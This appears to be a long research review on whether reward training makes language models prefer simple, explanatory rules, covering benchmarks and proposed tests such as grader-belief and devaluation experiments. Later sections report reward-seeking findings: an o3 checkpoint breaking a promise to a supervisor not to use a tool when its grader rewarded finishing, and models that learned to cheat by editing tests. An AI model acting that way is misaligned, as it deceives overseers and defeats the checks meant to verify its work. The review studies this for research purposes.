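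A base model given many attempts might guess the right answer without a valid argument. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, at least for that set.

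Pass@k has a weakness as a definition of what a model can do, however. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution, and training could never count as expanding its abilities. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and use numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice. A problem that needs a million attempts before training and one afterwards then effectively counts as newly solvable.

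A model can also start solving new problems while its average falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, while others were no longer solved. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both tests. Training on problems the model already solved frequently could lower pass@256. According to this study, reward can extend the range of problems a model solves, but too much practice on easy ones cancels the gain.

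*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common. Limited sampling could cause this harm, because rare answers are seldom sampled and so seldom rewarded. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), finds that apparently conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suits the task. It cites one training project that widened the range of solvable problems on some difficult tasks but reached a plateau on others. The dispute has narrowed largely to which problems and how much training produce a gain.

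### New combinations of known skills

A model can also do something new by combining skills it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested this with invented biographies, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. Some questions required a model to recall facts from its training, others required it to use facts in the prompt, and the hardest required both. Models trained by imitation on questions that required both answered 90% correctly when the facts and the chains of reasoning were familiar, but only 18% when they were new.

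Reward training closed this gap and produced the combined skill, but only in models that had first mastered each of the two skills separately. This may partly explain why studies disagree about whether RLVR amplifies existing skills or creates new ones, since the result could depend on what the base models had already learned.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reward could handle puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and formulas of unfamiliar shapes. They first learned balanced formulas such as (8 + 4) × (7 − 5), whose two halves can be calculated separately. They remained unreliable on formulas such as 30 − (2 × (7 − 4)), where each operation before the last needs the result of the one to its right. The models had therefore learned reusable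 parts, but not a procedure that works equally well for every formula.

### How reward can make a rare method common

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a task simple enough to show each step of this process. The model receives 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. This is called the parity task because the product depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. It is very hard for neural networks to give the answer immediately, but easy for them to multiply one number at a time and write down each result.

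The training text contained both kinds of answer. In one experiment, 25% of the examples were long and showed every step, while the other 75% gave only the final product. The model learned the long method well, but used it only as often as it occurred in the text. When it gave a short answer, it was guessing. Its accuracy with random sampling was therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%.

When the researchers instead always took the most probable next token, accuracy stayed near 50%, even after millions of examples. It rose only when long answers made up more than about a third of the text. The researchers also proved that the same threshold holds in a simplified model.

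A short calculation explains the figure. A long answer begins by repeating the first number. A short answer is a single number that the model can't predict, and it matches the first number half the time. If *p* is the share of long answers, then among answers that begin with the first number, long ones have weight *p* and short ones (1 − *p*)/2. The model continues only if *p* > (1 − *p*)/2, or *p* > 1/3, so at 25% it writes one number and stops.

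Reward training quickly shifts this balance toward long answers. Suppose the model samples 25 long answers and 75 short ones, and training keeps only the correct ones. All the long answers are correct, but only about half of the short ones are, so long answers make up 40% of those kept, which is more than a third. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a few training steps, and the typical answer grew from one number to 50. Starting reward training too early could fail because the model had not yet learned the long method well enough.

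The reward thus favored a general method over a guess because the method was right more often, even though the reward had no term for generality. This also depended on there being no penalty for length. If a penalty had removed slightly more than 0.01 of the reward for each number written, a guess would have earned more than the full calculation, although the rule behind the calculation is very short.

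The result fits both sides of the dispute about base models. The model could already do the task in Yue and colleagues' sense, because it sampled a correct calculation a quarter of the time. But the accuracy of its most probable answer rose from the level of guessing to perfect. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, if the training text contains correct worked examples, training by reward can succeed even when these are quite rare, but not when they become exponentially rarer as the problem grows.

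### What has to vary in training

In most of these experiments, reward could favor one rule over another only if the two earned different amounts, so the rule a system learned depended on what varied during training. "Go right" earned less than "go to the coin" once some coins were elsewhere, and ignoring the instructions stopped working once the instructions changed. The theorems on world models support a similar conclusion about variety in goals. Variation gives the better rule an advantage but doesn't guarantee that a system will learn it. Pan's agents encountered many laws and still did poorly, and a model can't benefit from a rule that it never samples.

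A designer who wants a system to learn explanations therefore has to work out which poorer rules would earn the same reward, and change the training conditions so that they no longer do. In the coin task, a system that always received records from the same coin could learn to answer "90% heads" without looking at the record. Using coins with different biases would require it to count the heads. Adding coins whose bias drifts over time would require it to check whether one number is enough to describe the coin. But no such change favours the shorter of two rules that make the same predictions in every case.

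## How parsimonious and accurate are the explanations of current models?

Training experiments show how a particular reward changes a model, but most use small models and a single kind of task. Researchers have also tested much more capable models after training. These tests measure how good a model's explanations are, but they can't show which part of the training made them good or bad.

### Explaining everything with few hypotheses

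*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) gives language models facts about an invented world and asks them to explain some observations. The categories in that world are made up, so the model can't answer from memory. In one example, rompuses and sarpers are two kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist of no particular kind. The model reads that all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy, which is true in this world but left out of the description.

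Such a system of categories is an ontology, and the facts that define it are its axioms. Sun and Saparov hid three kinds of axiom: that a category has a property, that an individual belongs to a category, and that one category is a kind of another. They made the tasks harder by adding levels of categories and hiding several axioms at once. In the versions with several hidden axioms, the average task with one level has 9 stated axioms, 10 observations and 3 hidden axioms. With four levels, the averages are about 47, 20 and 7.

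A model might answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This explains all three observations, so it counts towards weak accuracy. Strong accuracy requires the hidden axioms themselves, which are the simplest explanation. A quality score measures how far an answer falls short of them:

q = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hidden axiom).

Each appearance of a hypothesis in the step-by-step derivation of an observation counts as one use. The score is zero if any observation remains unexplained. "Dalpists are rainy" has three uses, one for each individual. An answer that gives the three narrower hypotheses instead scores ⅓, because each has only one use.

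Sun and Saparov illustrate the score with real animals. The hidden axioms are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals, and each has three uses. Suppose a model proposes five hypotheses instead:

- Fae is a tiger (three uses);
- all mammals are hairy (three uses);
- all rats are mammals (two uses);
- all squirrels are mammals (one use);
- all cats are hairy (one use).

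The five hypotheses are used 10 times in total, an average of 2 each, compared with 3 for the hidden axioms, so the score is ⅔, or about 0.67. The model missed the general fact about rodents, and its rule about cats is unnecessary because the rule about mammals already covers them.

Unlike minimum description length, this score counts hypotheses and ignores their length. This matters little here because every hypothesis is a short sentence in one of a few forms. In a richer language, a model could raise its score by joining many special cases into one long hypothesis. Sun and Saparov also compared the score with human judgement. For each of 100 tasks, three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three explanations. The score agreed with the majority in 79% of tasks, while a rule based on length agreed in 51%.

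### The gap between weak and strong accuracy

With one level of categories and one hidden axiom, the models generally scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden axioms, adding a second level lowered every model's score except GPT-4o's from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of hidden axioms rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, all the models still explained every observation in at least 20% of tasks, but they rarely found the simplest explanation.

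Sun and Saparov then compared two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4, with Meta's older Llama 3 70B. The OpenAI models did better on weak accuracy, strong accuracy and quality, regardless of the number of levels. On the easier tasks, weak accuracy was often close to 100%. Strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the researchers added levels. Even the OpenAI models therefore often gave explanations that were sufficient but needlessly complicated.

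The models' mistakes help explain the gap. A model might state that every gomper is rainy, then needlessly add that every dropant is rainy, although it had read that dropants are gompers. Or it might repeat an observation as its own explanation. Neither mistake lowers weak accuracy, but others do, such as reversing a rule (concluding that all rompuses are dalpists when all dalpists are rompuses) or inventing a category that isn't in the task.

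The sample prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but not for as few as possible. An unnecessary hypothesis might mean that the model failed to find the simpler answer, or that the prompt gave it no reason to leave anything out. Worked examples can show a model what kind of answer the researchers want. Eight examples with as many levels as the test improved strong accuracy and quality on tasks with three or four levels, while eight simpler examples did not help significantly.

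Reward training is one possible reason o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3 70B, since developers train reasoning models with verifiable rewards. The models also differ in developer, age and pretraining data, and o3 and GPT-5.4 reason at greater length before answering. Any of these differences could have produced the lead. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and give both versions this test.

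In their one training experiment, Sun and Saparov fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct answers to tasks of this kind, without using reward. Strong accuracy on new tasks rose by 11.0 percentage points when the tasks had one level of categories, but by only 1.5 points when they had four. So a model can learn to give simpler explanations by imitation, although in this case it improved little on the harder tasks.

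### Acting on a rule and stating it

A model that has found a rule should be able to use it. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with Hero's Journey, a set of text adventures in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian. The weapon needed depends on the guardian's class and role. Under one rule, a ranger adds 2 to the required size and a berserker adds 1, so a guardian who is both requires a weapon of size 3. The model reads accounts of earlier fights that together are enough to determine the rule, then meets a guardian with a new combination of class and role.

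Four of the eight tasks involve choosing an item in this way. In the other four, the hidden rule determines an extra step, such as a ritual or a potion, and may also determine whether that step comes before or after buying the weapon. The main score multiplies the success rate by an efficiency measure, which is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for a model that has to try every option. With five possible weapons, success on the second attempt has an efficiency of 0.375. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule in words, and another language model graded the answer.

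The table shows averages over the four tasks of each kind, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Choosing items: efficient success | Choosing items: rule stated | Finding steps: efficient success | Finding steps: rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

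The two best models chose items about as efficiently as people did, but they were much worse at explaining their choices. On the tasks about steps, they were far behind people at both. Only seven people took part, each on a small share of the tasks, so the human figures are rough. The models also had a limit of 512 tokens per response, which may have left them little room to reason.

A model that scores low on stating the rule could be using a rule it can't put into words, or succeeding without one. To find out which, the researchers varied the number of accounts. On several tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B improved with more accounts until there were enough to determine the rule, and then stopped improving, which suggests that they were using the rule.

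One item task gave a different result. In its rule, the guardian's role determines the weapon's size for some classes and its colour for others. Success peaked when the models had too few accounts to work out this rule, and then declined. It rose and fell with the chance of getting the right weapon by copying one from the accounts. A score for winning the fight would have rewarded this copying, just as a weak verifier rewards a list of trains.

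### Recovering altered laws of physics

Researchers have also tested whether language models can find equations in data, the task that Petersen's network learned by reward. Older benchmarks mostly contain well-known equations. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) points out that a language model may do well on them partly because it has memorized the answers.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) has 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, designed to prevent models from succeeding by recalling memorized equations. Some present a familiar equation in an unfamiliar form, and others add invented terms to known equations. When the benchmark appeared, the best system found the correct equation for 31.5% of the problems.

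A classical search program can find accurate equations without a language model. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) tests several methods on textbook equations and measures the share of each method's predictions that fall within 10% of the true value. The search program PySR scored 0.922 on its own and 0.958 when a language model directed its search. When a language model wrote the equations itself, the score was 0.892. These differences may mean little because results varied so much from problem to problem, but an accurate equation clearly doesn't prove that a system reasons about the data as a scientist would.

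*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests models on altered versions of real physical laws, so that remembering the originals isn't enough. One alteration, for example, changes an exponent from 2 to 3. The benchmark has 108 altered laws, made from 12 originals, and places each in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses its own experiments. In the simplest setting, it can experiment on the law directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model has to separate its effect from the rest. An answer is correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, even if the values of its physical constants differ.

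The table shows the percentage of laws that some of the models recovered.

| Model | All tasks | Slightly altered laws, simplest setting | Heavily altered laws, most complex setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 90.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 65.4 | 96.5 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 88.2 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is more informative than comparing o3 with Llama 3 70B, because DeepSeek built both R1 and V3 from the same base model. It then trained R1 to reason, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 recovered nearly five times as many laws as V3. However, R1's training also included worked examples, and it wrote about ten times as much text per task. Reward training may have helped mainly by teaching R1 to work on a problem for longer, which would improve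 its explanations without giving it any preference for good ones.

Access to a code interpreter helped weaker models but slightly hurt stronger ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, while Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. The researchers suggest that stronger models used the code to fit curves and settled for an equation that was good enough, though they call this evidence correlational.

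Small measurement errors also hurt the model's ability to recover laws more than its ability to make predictions. Random noise at a level of 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. As the noise increased further, the model recovered fewer laws, but its equations fit the data about as well as before. A reward for fit alone would therefore have fallen only slightly as the model missed more laws.

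*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on the same tasks for three lighter models. In a simple loop of reasoning and experiment, Gemini-3.7-Flash recovered 37.7% of the laws, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 46.6% and Muse-Glimmer-30B 66.5%. These results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Yu and colleagues also examined Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's errors. In 25.1% of its attempts, the model made claims that its own data did not support. In 15.7%, it recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The researchers then added a procedure that records every hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, has the model choose among four candidates at a time, and makes it review the whole record before it submits an answer. With this procedure, the two rates fell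 to 19.8% and 9.5%, and the share of laws recovered rose to 60.9%. Part of the weakness therefore lay in how the model handled its evidence, and the procedure reduced it without further training.

### Good predictions from bad laws

Real scientific problems rarely have a known correct answer to compare a model's answer with. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with data and published formulas. They tested 14 models, including some of the newest, and scored each proposed law on fit and validity. Fit measures how well the law predicts held-out data, on a scale where the best published formula gets 50 and perfect prediction gets 100. Validity is the share of scientific requirements that the law meets, such as physical constraints from the literature.

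In a separate test, the model experimented on a simulation to recover a published formula to which new terms had been added. The structure score is 50 if the model finds only the published formula and 100 if it finds the whole altered law.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
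| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

On average, GPT-6 predicts new data about as well as the best published formulas. It improved most clearly over GPT-5.5 in structure, scoring 14 points higher. The two models' differences in fit and validity are too small to be conclusive.

A law that fits better is only slightly more likely to be valid. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models whose laws for the same problem differed in fit. The law with the better fit was more valid in 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. When the difference in fit was large, the figure rose only to 66.4%. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

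The researchers rejected any formula whose real content was hidden in a lookup table or an excessive number of fitted constants. This happened in 0.8% of problems for GPT-6 and 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. As with the shortcuts that GPT-5 models produced in the train tasks, the rates differ greatly between models, and the results don't show why.

The weaker models' intermediate attempts also included laws as good as those of the leading models, but the weaker models often submitted a worse one as their final answer. A preference for better explanations should affect how a model chooses among hypotheses it has already found. A model that chooses a worse law could lack this preference, or it could have it but be a poor judge of which law is better.

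Other benchmarks separate prediction from explanation more directly. In DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, a model submits both a program that predicts how particles move and an explanation in words. Yu and colleagues found that their record-keeping procedure cut Gemini-3.7-Flash's prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the score for its explanations fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that on longer research problems, the best AI agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists, but the mechanisms they proposed offered much less scientific insight.

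### How people weigh simplicity against probability

Sun and Saparov conclude that current models fall short of human-level parsimony. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because people chose among explanations they were given, while the models had to produce their own. Other studies of how people explain things suggest that human judgement is an imperfect standard anyway.

In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose imaginary aliens with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or the alien had two diseases that each caused one. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. When they were told how common the diseases were and the two-disease answer was more likely, they needed disproportionately strong evidence to give up the simpler diagnosis. They did choose two diseases when the probabilities clearly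 supported that answer.

Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, while the other two each affect one in 20, independently of each other. One alien in 400 then has both, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease, an advantage of about 1.3 bits in description length. Someone who still chooses the single disease is giving simplicity more than 1.3 bits of weight beyond what the frequencies justify. A language model that did the same would look more parsimonious than one that followed the frequencies, but it would be wrong more often.

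People, like Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, are slow to give up a hypothesis when evidence conflicts with it. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game in which players see examples of a hidden category of numbers and guess which other numbers belong to it. Players who first see 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the category is numbers around 30. They keep this hypothesis even when the next examples are 24, 21, 36 and 39, which suggest multiples of 3. If 31 comes near the end instead, players settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the exception.

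Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a computer model of how people revise such guesses. A language model proposes a few hypotheses, each as a sentence and a short program. The system weights each hypothesis by how short its sentence is and how well its program fits the examples, and it revises the set as new examples arrive. The system reproduces the effect of example order. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, it considered five proposals at a time and matched human accuracy much better than an earlier method that searched 500,000 programs.

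In another game, where players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule, giving the system more computation eventually made it less like people. This suggests that people consider only a few hypotheses at once. Some of their preference for simple explanations may come from which hypotheses they think of, rather than how they judge them. But the researchers built the preference for short sentences into their system, so its success doesn't measure how strong that preference is in people.

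They also avoided language models trained by reward to reason, because their system needs many plausible hypotheses and they argue that reward training teaches a model to give only the answer with the highest reward. This fits the experiments in which reward training concentrated a model's probability on one accepted answer. Such training could make a model better at finding the right law but less useful for suggesting alternatives.

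### Correct proofs and explanatory proofs

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by AI, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A machine check is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Without a machine-checked proof, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves.

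A correct proof may still leave readers wondering why the theorem is true. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*². One can prove this by noting that it holds for *n* = 1 and that adding the next odd number turns *n*² into

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

Alternatively, one can arrange *n*² dots in a square. The next larger square needs one more dot at the end of each of the *n* rows, one at the end of each of the *n* columns, and one in the corner. That makes 2*n* + 1 new dots, which is the next odd number. Both arguments are correct and use the same equation, but many readers would say that only the second shows where the odd numbers come from.

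A proof checker would accept a formal version of either argument, and it would also accept a proof that worked through thousands of separate cases without a unifying idea. A developer who rewarded a model only for proofs that pass would reward all of these equally. The number of proofs that a model gets past a checker therefore measures how much it can prove, but not how well its proofs explain. Measuring that would require human judges, or a test of whether an idea from one proof helps to prove other theorems.

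## Tests that would tell a preference for explanation from pursuit of reward

Suppose a language model reads the record of 1,000 tosses and answers "90% heads", and the verifier checks the answer on new tosses. The model could give this same answer because it favours good explanations, because it has worked out what the verifier rewards, or out of habit. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on reward-seeking in language models, argues that when a scoring rule captures the intended behaviour perfectly, reasoning about the rule and genuinely doing the task lead to identical outputs. More tests of the same kind therefore can't distinguish the three causes. Researchers have to change the reward, or the model's beliefs about it, and see whether the explanations change too.

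### What each disposition predicts

The model in the coin example could prefer good explanations, track reward, or have a trained habit that aims at neither. The table shows how the model would behave in each case on six tests. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the output.

| Test | Explanatory preference | Reward-tracking | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations earn the same reward | Chooses the better one | Shows no steady leaning | Chooses the one that resembles past answers |
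| The system learns that the grader now pays for something else, and gets no feedback | Keeps giving good explanations, unless the loss is large | Switches | Carries on as before |
| Training continues with the reward reversed | Changes gradually | Can change abruptly | Changes gradually |
| For a small cost, an experiment would separate two hypotheses that earn the same | Pays for the experiment | Declines | Experiments if past training encouraged it, even when the result is useless |
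| The domain is new and has no known grader | Applies the same standards | Follows whatever grader it imagines | Chooses well only where the domain resembles training |
| The base model takes the same tests | Makes the same choices if the preference came from pretraining | Responds less to news about the grader if the tracking came from reward | Makes the same choices if the habit came from pretraining |

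These are pure cases. A real model might give up 1% of its reward for a better explanation but not 20%, and its behavior might track reward in programming tasks but not in conversation. The tests therefore measure how strongly a model favors explanation or reward in each kind of task.

### Two explanations with the same reward

The simplest test is to give the system two explanations that the verifier accepts and count how often it chooses the better one. Some existing experiments are close to this test. In the train tasks, for example, the GPT-5 models trained by reward nearly always gave a rule on the easiest levels, although a list would also have passed the weak check.

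This looks like a preference for rules, but the instructions asked for a rule, and a model that expected its grader to enforce them would have done the same. The two answers earned equal reward, but the model may not have expected that. In a stricter test, researchers would tell the model that both answers earn the same reward and check that it believes this. Even then, a model might choose the rule out of habit, because rules had earned more reward in its training.

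### Devaluation in rats

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because past reward has made pressing a habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished these possibilities by making the food unattractive.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe an experiment in which rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill after eating. When all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, the rats that disliked the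 lever's food pressed less than the control group.

The control group matters because illness might make rats press less in general. Withholding the food kept the rats from learning during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. To press less, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion pressed as much as other rats while no food came, but less once pressing produced food again, so a test with feedback would have missed their habit.

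According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to stop pressing a lever for devalued food after moderate training but continue after extensive training. Long training may not have the same effect on people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, note that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people with long training and failed each time.

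Schulz and Scheuber propose a machine version of the experiment to compare theories of compulsive behaviour. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that it no longer has value. Finally, they would test the copies without feedback and check whether each could still identify which response earned which outcome.

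The same design would work for explanations. A model would earn rewards for general rules, learn that the grader now rewards lists instead, and then receive new problems without scores. Switching to lists would show that it was pursuing reward. If it kept giving rules, the cause could be either a preference for explanation or a habit, so this test alone can't identify a preference.

Researchers would also have to check that information about what the grader rewards could affect the model's choices. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which rats fell ill once after drinking sugar solution. These rats later pressed a lever less for the solution only if they had tasted it again before the test. A model could similarly answer correctly when asked what the grader rewards, yet fail to use this information when writing an explanation.

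### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much like this one on language models, using coding style and honesty instead of explanations. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is close to reward-tracking.

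Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The documents therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. The researchers trained two copies of each model, with the parties' preferences swapped, and measured

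grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the other party favours it).

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the other party, and zero for one with a fixed habit.

The researchers tested four saved stages of a reward-training run for OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models from later stages sided with the grader more often. The models' choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less over the run, so the training had not simply made them more responsive to every authority.

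The effect on honesty was large. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, the late-stage model broke its promise in 87% of attempts. With the preferences swapped, it did so in 9%. The rates for an early-stage model were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

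To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users scored as leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a research group, had trained by rewarding solutions that passed the tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

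This is good evidence that reward-tracking increased during o3's training, although it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. A gap of zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that the new belief did not affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often answer questions about the documents correctly without applying the information in a task.

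The method would need another condition to test for a preference for explanation. If the grader rewards lists and users want rules, a model might give rules only to please the users. The documents should therefore also describe a case in which the grader rewards lists and users want them too. A model that still gave rules would not be doing so for reward or to please users, though it might be doing so out of habit.

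### Removing or reversing the reward

Another approach is to change the reward while training continues and measure how quickly the explanations get worse. But the speed depends heavily on factors other than the system's aims. For example, if every answer gets the same reward, training may not update the system, or a penalty for departing from the base model may gradually restore that model's behaviour.

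Reversing the reward is more informative. A model that pursues reward and notices the reversal could change its answers on every kind of problem almost at once, while training would have to weaken a habit or a preference for explanation gradually.

However, slow change is not evidence of a preference. Suppose a simple policy chooses only between the rule and the list, and the verifier starts to reward only the list. If training follows the exact gradient, a policy that starts out choosing the rule 99% of the time takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%. The 99% policy changes more slowly because it rarely produces the list and so is rarely rewarded.

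A fair test would therefore compare good explanations with an arbitrary habit, such as using single quotation marks, that the model shows just as often before the reversal. If the model gave up good explanations more slowly than the quotation marks, frequency alone could not explain the difference. That result still would not prove a preference, because rule-finding may be tied to many other skills that are hard to train away.

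*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a reversal experiment that doesn't change the model's parameters. Instead of giving reward, researchers would strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity after each move in a maze, then test the model without this interference. If the pattern works like reward, swapping strengthening and weakening should make the model pursue what it had learned to avoid. A similar experiment with explanations could show whether a model makes the same switch within a single conversation, where retraining can't be the cause.

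### Paying for an experiment

A system with a preference should also be willing to give something up to satisfy it. Suppose two hypotheses about a device fit all the data and would earn the same reward, and the model can give up 2% of that reward to run one more experiment. If the result can't affect its remaining reward, a model that pursues reward should decline, while one that prefers better explanations should sometimes accept.

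The model might also accept out of a habit of experimenting, so other trials should offer it a useless experiment that requires giving up the same amount of reward. In the useful experiment, one hypothesis gives a lamp a 90% chance of lighting up and the other gives it 10%. If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the result provides an average of 0.53 bits of information about which is true. In the useless experiment, both hypotheses predict the same result, so it provides none. A model acting only from habit would accept both experiments equally often.

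Models ran experiments in NewtonBench and in the odd-one-out tasks, but experimenting improved the score, so these experiments don't show whether the models preferred explanation or pursued reward. A test that distinguishes the two has to remove this advantage and convince the model that no later question will depend on the result.

### A domain with no known grader

Testing a model in a field where it doesn't know what a grader would reward might better show whether it prefers good explanations or pursues reward. A model that prefers good explanations should apply the same standards there, while a habit learned from reward should work only on problems that look like old ones. Researchers should choose problems in which the usual signs of a good explanation are misleading. For instance, if a coin's bias drifts over time, "90% heads" is short and familiar but wrong, and a model with a habit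 of brevity would still give that answer.

A habit that adapted correctly to every such change would effectively be a preference for explanation. The closest evidence of this kind comes from the rule-writing models, which reasoned more about rules after training even when nobody had asked for one. But they were still working on puzzles with a correct answer, which a model could easily treat as graded tasks.

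A reward-tracking model may also act as if it is being graded when it isn't. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late stage of o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Subtracting what the base model already does

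Researchers should also give every test to the base model. If the base model chooses the simpler explanation in 58% of cases and the trained model does so in 62%, reward training can account for only four of the trained model's twelve percentage points above chance.

But a base model may not follow instructions, and any further training could change its choices. A better comparison is a copy trained for the same number of steps, but with rewards unrelated to the quality of its explanations. Schulz and Scheuber report a similar comparison from their earlier work, which used sixteen pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in every pair.

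They also recommend comparing the trained model with a "told copy", the untrained model with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy also favours short rules after reading that it was rewarded for them, the trained model's preference might reflect only its knowledge of how a model with that training would be expected to behave.

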